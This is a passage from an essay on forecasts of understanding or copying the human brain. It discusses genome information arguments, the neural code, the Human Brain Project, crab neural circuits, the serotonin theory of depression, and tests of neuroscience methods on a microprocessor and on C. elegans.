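The report of Kurzweil's 2010 talk included this qualification. Immediately after the calculation, he said that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it and gave it knowledge. Myers's first post quoted the calculation but stopped just before that remark.

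Novella's point about development makes it harder to say which parts of the brain's design are there from the start and which come from experience. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for several weeks, and afterwards most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The basic wiring of vision therefore depends on experience. But the brain can need an input without getting much information from it, just as a seed needs water to grow but the water doesn't determine what kind of plant it becomes. Almost any ordinary visual scene will do for a kitten, so a short description of such scenes may replace the exact images it saw.

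The developing brain also produces some of its own input. Before a mammal can see, waves of activity pass across its retinas, and when researchers disrupt these waves, connections in the visual system form abnormally. The cells that make the waves grow from the same genome, so this input adds little to the total.

### A wiring list would not fit

The brain's connections show how much these rules and inputs must accomplish. Suppose that the genome listed them one by one. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. To name the target of each, the list must pick one neuron out of 86 billion, which takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits:

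10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

The list would be about 600,000 times larger than the uncompressed genome, which is 750 million bytes, and 9 million times larger than Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome. Kurzweil himself had told Lanier that the connection data was a million times greater than the information in the genome.

The list could be shorter. Most neurons connect to others nearby, and if each neuron's targets were all among a million neighbours, 20 bits per synapse would be enough. The order of a neuron's targets doesn't matter either, so leaving it out saves about 9 more bits per synapse. With both savings, the list is still more than 100,000 times the size of the genome, and it would be longer if it included the strength of each synapse and the chemicals it uses.

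The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, with about 5,600 connections among them. Identifying the target of each connection takes just over 8 bits, so the whole list would take less than 6 kilobytes. The genome has about 100 million base pairs and could hold the list some 4,000 times, though worms may not store their connections as a list.

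In humans the connections have to come from rules, chance and learning. A rule can require very little genetic information. The fruit fly's *Dscam1* gene, for example, lets each neuron avoid its own branches without any gene specifying where each branch should go. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil similarly argued that the genome specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness, and that the connections then organise themselves as the person encounters the world.

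The figure of 450 terabytes is the size of one particular description, and a short program can produce a long list, such as the digits of pi. The figure therefore does not show that the brain is too complex to match. It also does not show that genes have little influence on the wiring, because genes may determine the rules that help produce it. The figure matters more for attempts to copy a brain by scanning it. The scan has to record the connections that rules, chance and a lifetime of learning have produced, because the genome does not contain enough information to recover them.

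### Yudkowsky's version and Hallquist's objection

In June 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. According to *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that the brain was not very complicated compared with the operating system Windows Vista, because at least 90 percent of the genome's 750 megabytes was junk and only 30,000 genes served the whole body. He added that each side of the cerebral cortex had only 52 major areas.

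His gene count was too high by then, but a lower count would, if anything, have helped his case. Biologists disagreed more about junk DNA. One commenter on his argument pointed out that switches far from a gene may control it. Yudkowsky replied that DNA that collects mutations freely over long periods is unlikely to be doing anything. Another commenter cited an exception, a stretch of zebrafish DNA that had changed almost freely since the fish and human lineages split. Zebrafish developed abnormally without it, and the human version corrected the defect even though its sequence was very different.

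Such cases may mean the true figure is above 8 percent. But DNA can be necessary without carrying much information. Suppose a million base pairs serve only to keep two other stretches the right distance apart, and any sequence would do. A description of the genome would then need only the length of that stretch, which takes about 20 bits, instead of its full sequence, which takes 2 million.

Chris Hallquist, who transcribed the debate, answered Yudkowsky in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* (2012). His first objection was that the count of 52 large areas doesn't show how complicated the wiring inside them is. He was right, and the count itself was also unreliable. It comes from a 1909 map, and in 2016 Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas in each hemisphere.

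Hallquist thought the argument from the genome was more plausible, especially if Yudkowsky had Kolmogorov complexity in mind. But he wrote that a simple genome does not guarantee a simple brain, because the environment supplies information too. His example was the ocular dominance columns, bands of cells in the visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, which he said fail to form in animals raised in darkness. This was a poor example, because Horton and Hocking had found in 1996 that newborn monkeys have these columns before they have seen anything. Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on kittens support his point better.

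Readers who replied to *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* mostly granted that the environment adds information but denied that this mattered for AI. One reader wrote that a newborn can already learn despite having had little input, so the genome still limits the complexity needed for a system that learns. Another thought it would not be hard to raise an AI in surroundings like those in which humans grow up. On this view, engineers have to program only the learning system, which gets the rest of the information from its environment.

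This is a good answer to the claim that the environment makes the task larger, but it is incomplete. Evolution fitted the human learner to a human body and childhood, and a program of the same length might need different experience, or much more of it.

### How hard a short program is to find

Yudkowsky also drew a conclusion about difficulty, saying that if something as small as the brain's design is so powerful, it probably embodies a thousand deep mathematical insights into intelligence. A little later he estimated that researchers needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality, and "definitely not" one or a thousand. He may have meant insights of different sizes, but he gave no way of counting them and called his estimate intuitive.

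Hallquist doubted that compactness implied insight. If Microsoft told its programmers to make Windows as compressible as possible, they would find ways to reuse code but learn little about how to build a more powerful operating system. Evolution may have led to similar reuse, with one gene yielding several proteins or one protein doing different jobs in different tissues. A reader disagreed, citing a project that aimed to do the work of Windows, Office and a web browser in about 20,000 lines of code. Its programmers reused code heavily, and he thought the result was more flexible than the original. Software can be made compact with or without improving its design, so we cannot tell from the genome's size which happened in the brain.

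Size is also a bad guide to how long a search will take. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, but no existing computer could find one by trying every possibility. *Complexity of Intelligence* ended by joking that there were "only" 2^(400 million) programs of 50 million bytes to try, a number with about 120 million digits. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for every object. One commenter on the debate thought that a megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be much harder to understand than a petabyte (a billion times as much data) that mostly listed parts.

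Engineers do not search blindly. Many different programs might be intelligent, and a method that improves a program step by step can ignore nearly all the possibilities. Evolution worked this way and took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours, though it was not directed at producing intelligence. Engineers might find a program of 50 million bytes in ten years or in several centuries, so Kurzweil needed other grounds for his estimate of two decades.

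In 2011, Yudkowsky made a related point against those who expect a long wait for human-level AI. He said people know why building a star is hard, because they can say how much hydrogen they would have to gather. He argued that building a mind feels enormously hard because people can't say what it would take, but they really know only that the task confuses them. If he is right, ignorance of the brain is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including those that put human-level AI many decades away.

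## Forecasts of how fast brain science would advance (2008 to 2023)

Kurzweil's date for understanding the brain depended on how quickly neuroscience would advance, the subject of premise 3. The science writer John Horgan argued that it would advance slowly in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He quoted several neuroscientists, including the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, and stressed that nobody knew the "neural code".

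### The unknown neural code

A neural code is a set of rules that turns the electrical pulses of neurons into perceptions, memories, emotions and decisions. In a 2004 article carried by BrainHQ, the neuroscientist John Chapin ranked it with the origin of the universe and the origin of life among the great scientific mysteries. Horgan explained in Scientific American in 2013 that brain projects were worse off than the Human Genome Project because neuroscientists had not worked out the neural code. Geneticists had worked out the genetic code decades earlier, so they already knew which three-letter groups of DNA stand for which parts of a protein.

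Neuroscientists do have candidates for the neural code. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian found that touch-sensitive neurons fire faster when the pressure on them increases. This is a rate code, in which only the number of pulses in a given time matters. In a temporal code, the timing of the pulses matters too. Horgan gave the example of the sequences 010101 and 100011, where each 1 is a pulse. Both contain three pulses, so they mean the same thing in a rate code but can mean different things in a temporal code. With six time slots, a rate code can distinguish seven messages (from no pulses to six), and a temporal code up to 2⁶ = 64.

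In other proposals, many neurons carry the message together. Francis Crick, for instance, favoured a code in which large groups of neurons fire at exactly the same moment. The brain may use several codes at once, and Horgan added in *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that these codes may constantly change with experience.

So neuroscientists could often identify what makes a particular cell fire, but they did not know which features of its firing the rest of the brain uses, or how the firing of many cells produces a decision.

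Edelman's own theory gives a reason to doubt that there is one code to find. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987) he proposed that the developing brain produces a great variety of connections, and that experience then strengthens some groups of neurons at the expense of others. If so, every brain ends up with its own arrangement, and a researcher who deciphered one person's would have to start again with the next. Edelman still thought people might one day build a conscious machine, and in 2008 he and Eugene Izhikevich published a model of the mammalian brain with a million simulated neurons.

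Engineers have also made useful devices without knowing the code. Cochlear implants let many deaf people follow speech by stimulating the auditory nerve with a crude version of the normal signal. Horgan noted that the brain may develop new codes to cope with such devices. Such adaptation would help implant designers but not anyone trying to build a whole brain.

Torsten Wiesel, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on vision, told Horgan in 1998 that scientists needed "at least a century, maybe even a millennium" to understand the brain.

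### Seven doublings

Kurzweil thought that estimates like Wiesel's came from projecting the current pace of research forward in a straight line. In his 2010 reply to Myers he used the Human Genome Project as a counterexample. Halfway through its planned 15 years, he wrote, the project had read only 1 percent of the genome and many sceptics declared it a failure. But its output was doubling every year:

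share completed after n more years = 1% × 2ⁿ

Since 2⁷ = 128, the project was only seven doublings from completion, and it finished about seven years later, in 2003. Kurzweil expected brain science to advance similarly because computers and brain scanners were also improving exponentially.

Novella accepted the example but doubted that it applied to the brain. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, he pointed out that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, whereas neuroscientists find more complexity the more they study the brain. To illustrate, he imagined a technology in which each 1 percent improvement is ten times as difficult as the one before.

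His figures assume that researchers' tools double in power every year. If each 1 percent of the work is ten times harder than the last, each takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, years even as the tools improve, and the whole job takes about 330 years. If the difficulty stays constant, researchers with the same tools get from 1 percent to the end in seven years. Exponential improvement in tools is therefore little help in predicting the date unless we also know how quickly the problem gets harder.

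If anything, Novella gave the genome project too much credit. The sequence it declared complete in 2003 covered about 92 percent of the genome. Most of the rest consisted of long repeats that the machines of the time could not put in order, and researchers did not publish a full sequence until 2022.

Novella's other example, speech recognition, was one of Kurzweil's own specialities, and it has not held up well. Novella cited it as a technology with diminishing returns, but in 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their system made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone calls. A problem that gets steadily harder with one method may become much easier with another. Novella allowed for this when he wrote that nobody can predict the breakthroughs and obstacles in any particular technology.

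David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, made a related objection the following year. In *The Singularity is Far*, Linden (2011) agreed that biologists' data was growing exponentially, but thought their understanding was growing only linearly. One of his examples was the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. He called it a wonderful tool that had led to few "Eureka!" moments. He thought the main advances in genetics, such as the discovery that chemical changes to DNA can silence genes, had come slowly from small laboratories rather than from huge data sets.

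Linden was disputing Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds to computers in the late 2030s. He also doubted an earlier step, in which tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries by the late 2020s. The robots would be seven microns across, much wider than the gaps between brain cells. Linden compared one to a Volkswagen Beetle crossing a car park full of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables running through the gaps. As of late 2026, nobody has built such a robot.

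Linden expected scientists to solve the mysteries of the brain eventually. But like Kurzweil, he had no way to measure understanding of the brain, and he based his view that it grows linearly on his impression of a few discoveries.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, just before that year's Singularity Summit in New York, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* noted. They called the kind of slowdown Novella had described the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and must keep expanding and revising their theories. According to Big Think, Allen compared people trying to engineer a brain to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

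The two authors expected the brake to release one day, because the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics. But they predicted that at the end of the century people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

They argued against the understanding route on the grounds that neuroscience would have to speed up enormously to explain cognition by 2045, and that science does not advance on a schedule. Their examples of discoveries, as listed by AI Impacts, include long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of synapses through use) and neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to reorganise itself). Such discoveries come at irregular intervals, so a smooth curve does not predict when the next one will come.

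They argued against the copying route by comparing it to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy. The diagram would not be enough, because one must also know how the parts work together. They wrote that researchers had made hundreds of attempts, in many organisms, to link simulated neurons into a working whole, and that all had shown that one must know a vast amount about what the neurons do.

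The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that a sufficiently detailed model of a bird's body would fly whether or not its makers understood flight. He argued that understanding tells engineers which details they can leave out, so those who can include every detail don't need it. He compared building such a model to playing a recording of a song without understanding music. He expected computers to become powerful enough within a century to model a whole brain at a low level.

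But unlike a recording, which only repeats existing sounds, a copied brain would have to respond to things the original never met. Its makers would need to know how its parts behave, and Allen and Greaves argued that this knowledge was also scarce and not growing exponentially. Hanson partly answered this by arguing that a device that processes signals has to be insensitive to most of what happens around it, so he expected that much of the brain's chemistry would not matter. One reader, a biologist, doubted that this held for long-term memory, because alcohol and concussion disrupt it so easily. Hanson replied that storing and retrieving memories is part of the same signal processing and should be robust too.

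Allen and Greaves argued against the engineering route on the grounds that AI programs were narrow and brittle. A chess program could not use its skill in another game, and a medical program full of facts about the body could not infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. They expected the complexity brake to slow AI research as well. This is the weakest part of the essay in hindsight, since AI systems have become far more general while remaining very unlike brains. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb said that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

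The example of birds also supports the engineering route more than it counts against it, as Hanson noticed, because people built aeroplanes long before anyone could simulate a bird. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, rewrites objections to AI as objections to flying machines. One is that a diagram of a bird's bones, muscles and wing surfaces might be too coarse to explain how it flies. That may be true, but people still built machines with propellers and fixed wings. The parallel does not give a date for AI, however. The Wright brothers could measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel, but AI researchers in 2011 had no comparable measure of progress towards general intelligence.

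### Kurzweil's reply and the lack of a measure

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only a 2001 essay. He also made several substantive points.

Allen and Greaves had written that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and will work only until it doesn't. Kurzweil answered that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the combined effect of many unpredictable events, since a gas as a whole is highly predictable even though no one can predict the path of a single molecule. The analogy shows that irregular discoveries can produce a regular trend, but not that the trend will continue, because physicists can explain why a gas behaves as it does and nobody has a comparable theory of research.

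He also denied that he wanted to copy a brain without understanding it, and again argued from the size of the genome that the brain must contain a great deal of repetition. So he and his critics agreed that his plan required understanding the brain, but disagreed about how much there was to understand.

To show that software, like hardware, improves, Kurzweil cited a production planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example shows that software does not always lag behind hardware. But the programmers, unlike anyone trying to explain cognition, knew exactly what problem they were solving and could time every improvement.

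AI Impacts concluded in its summary of the essay that Allen and Greaves had not given enough support for their claims about the pace of research. Others with at least as much expertise disagreed with them. Settling the disagreement would require comparable measures of what brain science and AI had achieved and how fast each was advancing. Without those measures, claims that progress is slow and the goal is far away are not enough to estimate a date.

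Linden's description of steady, linear progress is consistent with very different finish dates, as two invented examples show. If neuroscientists had explained 10 percent of cognition by 2011 and were adding 1 percentage point a year, they would finish in 2101. If they had explained 40 percent and were adding 2 points a year, they would finish in 2041, before Kurzweil's deadline. Nobody in the debate could say which example was nearer the truth. Myers had made the same complaint about Kurzweil a year earlier.

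### Nicolelis on computability

In February 2013, Miguel Nicolelis told the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that "downloads will never happen," according to a report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. His objection does not depend on the pace of research. Two years later, he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel expanded the argument in a monograph, *The Relativistic Brain*, claiming that no Turing machine could simulate the brain's capacities. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that, given enough time and memory, can do any calculation a digital computer can.

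*Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (Danaylov, 2015) introduces an interview that covers the central distinction in Nicolelis and Cicurel's theory, between computable information and a non-computable kind they call Gödelian. The name comes from Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The theory also gives an important role to the electromagnetic fields that the brain's activity produces.

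Neither point establishes a barrier. Computers routinely approximate electromagnetic fields to whatever accuracy engineers need, so Nicolelis would have to show that the brain depends on details that no approximation can capture. Gödel's theorem limits consistent systems of rules, but people make mistakes and contradict themselves, so the theorem does not show that people can do something a machine cannot. Nicolelis also compared the brain to the stock market, which nobody can predict, but unpredictable processes can still be simulated. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, yet their models produce realistic weather.

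A digital emulation of a mouse brain that behaved just like the mouse would be strong evidence against Nicolelis whenever it arrived, but it would be consistent with Allen and Greaves's forecast if it arrived in 2090. If Nicolelis is right, even a tenfold increase in the speed of neuroscience would bring a digital copy no closer.

Cicurel and Nicolelis listed 23 predictions that others could use to test their theory. Nicolelis repeated the claim about Turing machines in *The human brain, the true creator of everything* (2018). According to Noema, he directed much of his criticism at the Human Brain Project. That project is the clearest test of an optimistic forecast from these years.

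### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began the Blue Brain project with IBM in 2005. In July 2009 he told a TED conference that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". He called the planned model a simulation, but in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it would be an emulation.

Later that year a competitor at IBM, Dharmendra Modha, announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. It ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors, according to Inference. Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM calling the announcement a scam, because Modha's simulated neurons were much simpler than real ones.

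Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who studies connectomes, thought the letter raised doubts about Markram's work too. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from his 2012 book *Connectome*, he wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. He thought Blue Brain's lack of a well-defined criterion for success was a potentially fatal flaw. Judges could give a finished emulation a version of the Turing test by trying to tell it from the original. But that test is useless until the copy is nearly perfect, and researchers need to know much earlier whether they are on the right track.

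A simulation can have more neurons than a human brain without working like one. In November 2012 Modha's group at IBM reported a simulation of 530 billion very simple neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. It reached the number of neurons in Markram's goal seven years early, but it could not think, and IBM did not claim that it was biologically realistic.

Seung gave Markram credit for the detail of his simulated neurons, each of which had hundreds of electrical compartments. The wiring was the weak point, because no one had a connectome of the cortex. Blue Brain instead used Peters' Rule, which assumes that wherever two neurons' fibres touch, a synapse forms with a certain probability. Researchers had already found exceptions to this rule. Biologists had the opposite problem with the worm *C. elegans*, since they had its wiring but lacked good models of its neurons. Seung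 thought an emulation would need both.

### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for one of its largest research grants. The project was to receive more than $1 billion over ten years and involve more than 150 institutions. The neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky called reverse-engineering the brain in that time a fantasy. "Nothing will come close to it in a decade," he said, as quoted by Horgan in Scientific American. Horgan himself objected that neuroscientists did not know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out.

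The project started in October 2013, and in mid-2014 its leaders dropped a group of studies on cognition from the core programme. On 7 July neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter warning that the project was too narrow and likely to miss its goals. They asked for an independent review of its science and management, and threatened to boycott its associated grants. More than 700 researchers eventually signed. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015. The three-man executive board that included Markram gave up control, and studies of cognition returned to the programme.

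Danaylov listed "the collapse of the Human Brain Project" among the topics of his 2015 interview with Nicolelis and Cicurel, but the project continued with different aims until September 2023. It spent about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million.

For that money, the project produced an atlas of the human brain, with three-dimensional maps of more than 200 regions, and EBRAINS, an online service where researchers share data and models. It also developed computers with brain-inspired circuits. One group built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons locate the source of seizures, and began testing them in a clinical trial. The project did not produce a working model of a human brain.

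The project is an imperfect test of Markram's forecast, because for most of its life its aims were no longer the ones he had promised to achieve. Blue Brain is a better test, because it continued separately with Swiss money and kept its original approach. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published its model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The model had about 31,000 neurons, and a human brain has nearly 2.8 million times as many. When the ten years ran out in 2019, nobody had built a human brain by any method.

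## Tests of what neurotransmitters, wiring and recordings explain (2012 to 2023)

Supporters of the large brain projects hoped that enough data about neurons and their connections would reveal how the brain works. Researchers have tested that hope on a 1970s computer chip, the nerves of a crab's stomach and the nerves in a worm's head, because each is small enough for them to know nearly all its parts. Psychiatrists have argued about the idea that low serotonin causes depression, which is probably the best-known attempt to explain a mental state by a single chemical. The results bear on premise 2, about genes and brain chemistry, and premise 3, about the rest of neuroscience.

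### One circuit with many rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Biologists mapped its connections decades ago by recording from the neurons with electrodes, so they know which synapses excite and which inhibit, information the 1986 worm wiring diagram lacked. The ganglion produces two main rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm moves teeth inside the stomach to chew food, and the faster pyloric rhythm filters the chewed food.

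In the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in turn. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the others. A neuron called LP recovers and fires next, a group called PY follows, and then the pacemaker starts again.

The wiring alone does not determine what the circuit does, because other neurons release neuromodulators into the ganglion and more arrive in the blood. According to Harris-Warrick's *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks*, these inputs change the pyloric circuit's output by determining which neurons are active, altering the strength of the synapses, and changing how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other. When researchers cut off the neurons that supply many of the modulators, the pyloric rhythm slows and the timing of its phases shifts, according to *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects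 of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending Modulatory Inputs* (2015).

The neuroscientist Cornelia Bargmann found the same pattern in worms, flies and the vertebrate retina. In *Beyond the connectome* (2012), she wrote that each wiring map encodes several circuits, some active at a given moment and others latent. In *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012), Marder similarly called the connectome a "minimal structure" from which neuromodulators build the working circuits.

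In the worm *C. elegans*, for example, the ADL neurons detect a pheromone. Their chemical synapses drive the worm away from the pheromone, while their gap junctions make it more likely to gather with other worms. A biologist with only the wiring diagram can see both sets of connections but cannot tell which will determine the worm's behavior.

The neurons that control a crab's stomach provide only indirect evidence about human thought, but mammalian brains also use neuromodulators, so there is little reason to expect their wiring to be easier to interpret.

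### Many circuits with one rhythm

Circuits with very different settings can also produce the same rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the pyloric circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They combined several versions of each neuron with several strengths for each synapse, which gave about 20 million circuits. About 450,000 of these, or 2 percent, produced a rhythm within the range biologists had measured in animals, although their synapses and neurons differed greatly. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result from another model. Among circuits with nearly the same rhythm, seven of the 15 settings varied over more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

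Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reported that real crabs also vary, with many of the properties that matter to the circuit differing two- to sixfold between animals. She suggested that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution.

This is possible because a circuit has many more settings than its rhythm has features, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) explains. Suppose a rhythm depended only on the product of two settings, and the healthy value was 16. One crab could have settings of 2 and 8, and another 8 and 2. Averaging the two animals would give 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so the average crab would be unhealthy. Golowasch and colleagues found this problem in a more realistic model in 2002. They averaged the settings of many model neurons that each fired one pulse per cycle, and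 the resulting neuron fired three.

Copying a brain may therefore not require the exact value of every setting. But the values must work together, so data pooled from several animals may not describe any working brain. Errors in the wiring may also matter less than errors in the neurons' own electrical properties, which electron micrographs do not show. In simulations reported in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), the pyloric rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to those properties.

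A copy that behaves normally may still contain errors. Marder found that crabs with different settings all coped well with large changes in their surroundings, and that their differences showed only when extreme conditions made the rhythm break down.

### Serotonin and depression

The serotonin theory of depression grew out of the effects of drugs. In the 1950s, doctors reported that reserpine, which depletes serotonin and related chemicals, could bring on symptoms of depression, and that some drugs that raise the levels of these chemicals relieved the symptoms (*Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, 2026). The psychiatrist Alec Coppen proposed in 1967 that a lack of serotonin might cause the illness, according to *Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023). From the 1990s, drugs such as Prozac made the idea famous. They block the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes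 serotonin from synapses, leaving more of it there.

Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *The serotonin theory of depression*, examined 17 studies, most of which pooled the results of earlier research. The studies fell into six areas, and these were the main findings:

- **Body fluids.** People with depression had normal levels of a breakdown product of serotonin in their spinal fluid. The largest analysis covered 1,002 people.
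- **Genes.** In a study of 115,257 people, a common variant of the transporter gene made no difference to the odds of depression. It made no difference among people who had experienced childhood trauma either.
- **Depletion.** Volunteers took a drink designed to lower their supply of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin. Most healthy people's moods did not change.
- **Scans.** Depressed people had fewer serotonin transporters in some brain areas. Moncrieff and colleagues reasoned that this would leave more serotonin in the synapses rather than less, and that earlier use of antidepressants might explain it.

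"The serotonin theory of depression" (2022), an umbrella review, found no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes depression, though it reported that 11 of the 17 studies it covered met fewer than half of the quality criteria.

Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023), in *A leaky umbrella has little value*, replied that this conclusion was overstated. Their best point was about depletion studies, in which Moncrieff and colleagues had written that people diagnosed with depression showed "slightly greater" falls in mood after the drink than after a sham. In the analysis Moncrieff's team cited, recovered patients who were taking no drugs had a fall of 1.9 standard deviations, which is very large. But the 95 percent confidence interval was wide (0.78 to 3.02), and the estimate dropped to 1.06 when the analysts left out one unusual study.

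Jauhar and colleagues also thought the scans had been misread, since people might have fewer transporters because they have fewer serotonin neurons. They cited a newer study in which 17 depressed patients released less serotonin than healthy people when given amphetamine. They called testing a single gene variant outdated, because many genes contribute to depression. Möller and Falkai criticised the selection of studies on similar grounds in *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* (2023).

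Lowering serotonin does not depress most healthy people, which is strong evidence against the popular idea that depression is simply a shortage of serotonin. Serotonin may still play a role in people who are already vulnerable, as Jauhar and colleagues argued. If they are right, the same chemical change affects people differently, much as a neuromodulator's effect depends on the circuit it reaches.

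Jauhar and colleagues cited the success of antidepressants in some patients as support for their view. But a drug can relieve a condition without reversing its cause, as paracetamol lowers a fever without treating the infection. Prozac and similar drugs block the serotonin transporter within hours, yet patients usually take weeks to feel better, so slower changes in the brain probably matter as well. Serotonin also acts through 14 known types of receptor, so raising its level can affect different cells differently. Large doses of tryptophan raised brain serotonin but did not relieve depression, according to *Serotonin and Depression* (2005).

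Even if researchers proved that low serotonin causes depression, most of the illness would remain unexplained. They would still have to show how the shortage alters particular circuits and how those circuits make a person dwell on past failures. This gap supports the part of premise 2 about brain chemistry. However, an unexplained illness is weaker evidence about copying a brain, for the reason Koene gave about repair and replication.

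### Neuroscientists and a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can't easily check their methods on a brain, because nobody knows how it works well enough to judge the results. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik joked that his colleagues would study a radio by shooting metal particles at many identical radios and recording which damaged parts went with which faults. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, extended the joke to neuroscience, and Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a version of the experiment.

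Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its computations. That team then wrote a simulation accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording used it to start up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and recorded the activity of every transistor.

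They first disabled the transistors one at a time, as biologists do with neurons, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need while starting up, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", in the way that newspapers wrote about a grammar gene.

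Jonas and Kording's other methods also found real patterns in the chip:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups with distinct roles, such as storing a value | How the groups work together to run a program |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that responded strongly to particular brightness levels | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting the brightness |
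| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination across a sample of 64 | What the coordinated activity was for |
| Averaging the activity of each region | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some true influences between regions | At least one real influence, and it suggested one that did not exist |
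| Summarising all the activity as six signals | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes an instruction |

A student of electrical engineering would say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. None of the methods led to that description, even with complete data.

Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too freely from chips to brains. A small team designed the 6502 chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Neurons also have far more inputs than transistors, and many more of them work at once. Methods that fail on a chip may therefore do better on a brain. For example, researchers can estimate where a rat is from the firing of cells in its hippocampus, although this doesn't show how the rat calculates its position.

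Other differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has only one type of transistor, behaves identically every time and can be altered at will. The failure is therefore a fair warning about the methods. It does not show what a good neuroscientist could achieve, because nobody played the games, and Jonas and Kording did not have the chip repeat a single operation, although they thought doing so would have made the disabling experiment more informative. They also wrote that anyone who already suspected the chip had circuits for addition could have looked for them. In their view, neuroscientists could understand a processor, but not with the approaches the field was then using.

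The simulation could run *Donkey Kong* because its makers knew the chip's wiring and how a transistor behaves. Jonas and Kording could not work out from the same data how the chip was organised. This supports Hanson's claim that people can copy a machine without a theory of it, though nobody can yet describe a neuron's responses as exactly as a transistor's.

### Activating a worm's neurons one by one

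Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly tested how well wiring predicts activity in the worm. They engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate a single neuron and a fluorescent protein showed which other neurons responded. They held each of 113 worms still for up to 40 minutes and activated a neuron every 30 seconds. In all, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. A signal reliably passed from one neuron to the other in 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent. The true share is probably higher, because their statistical test was strict.

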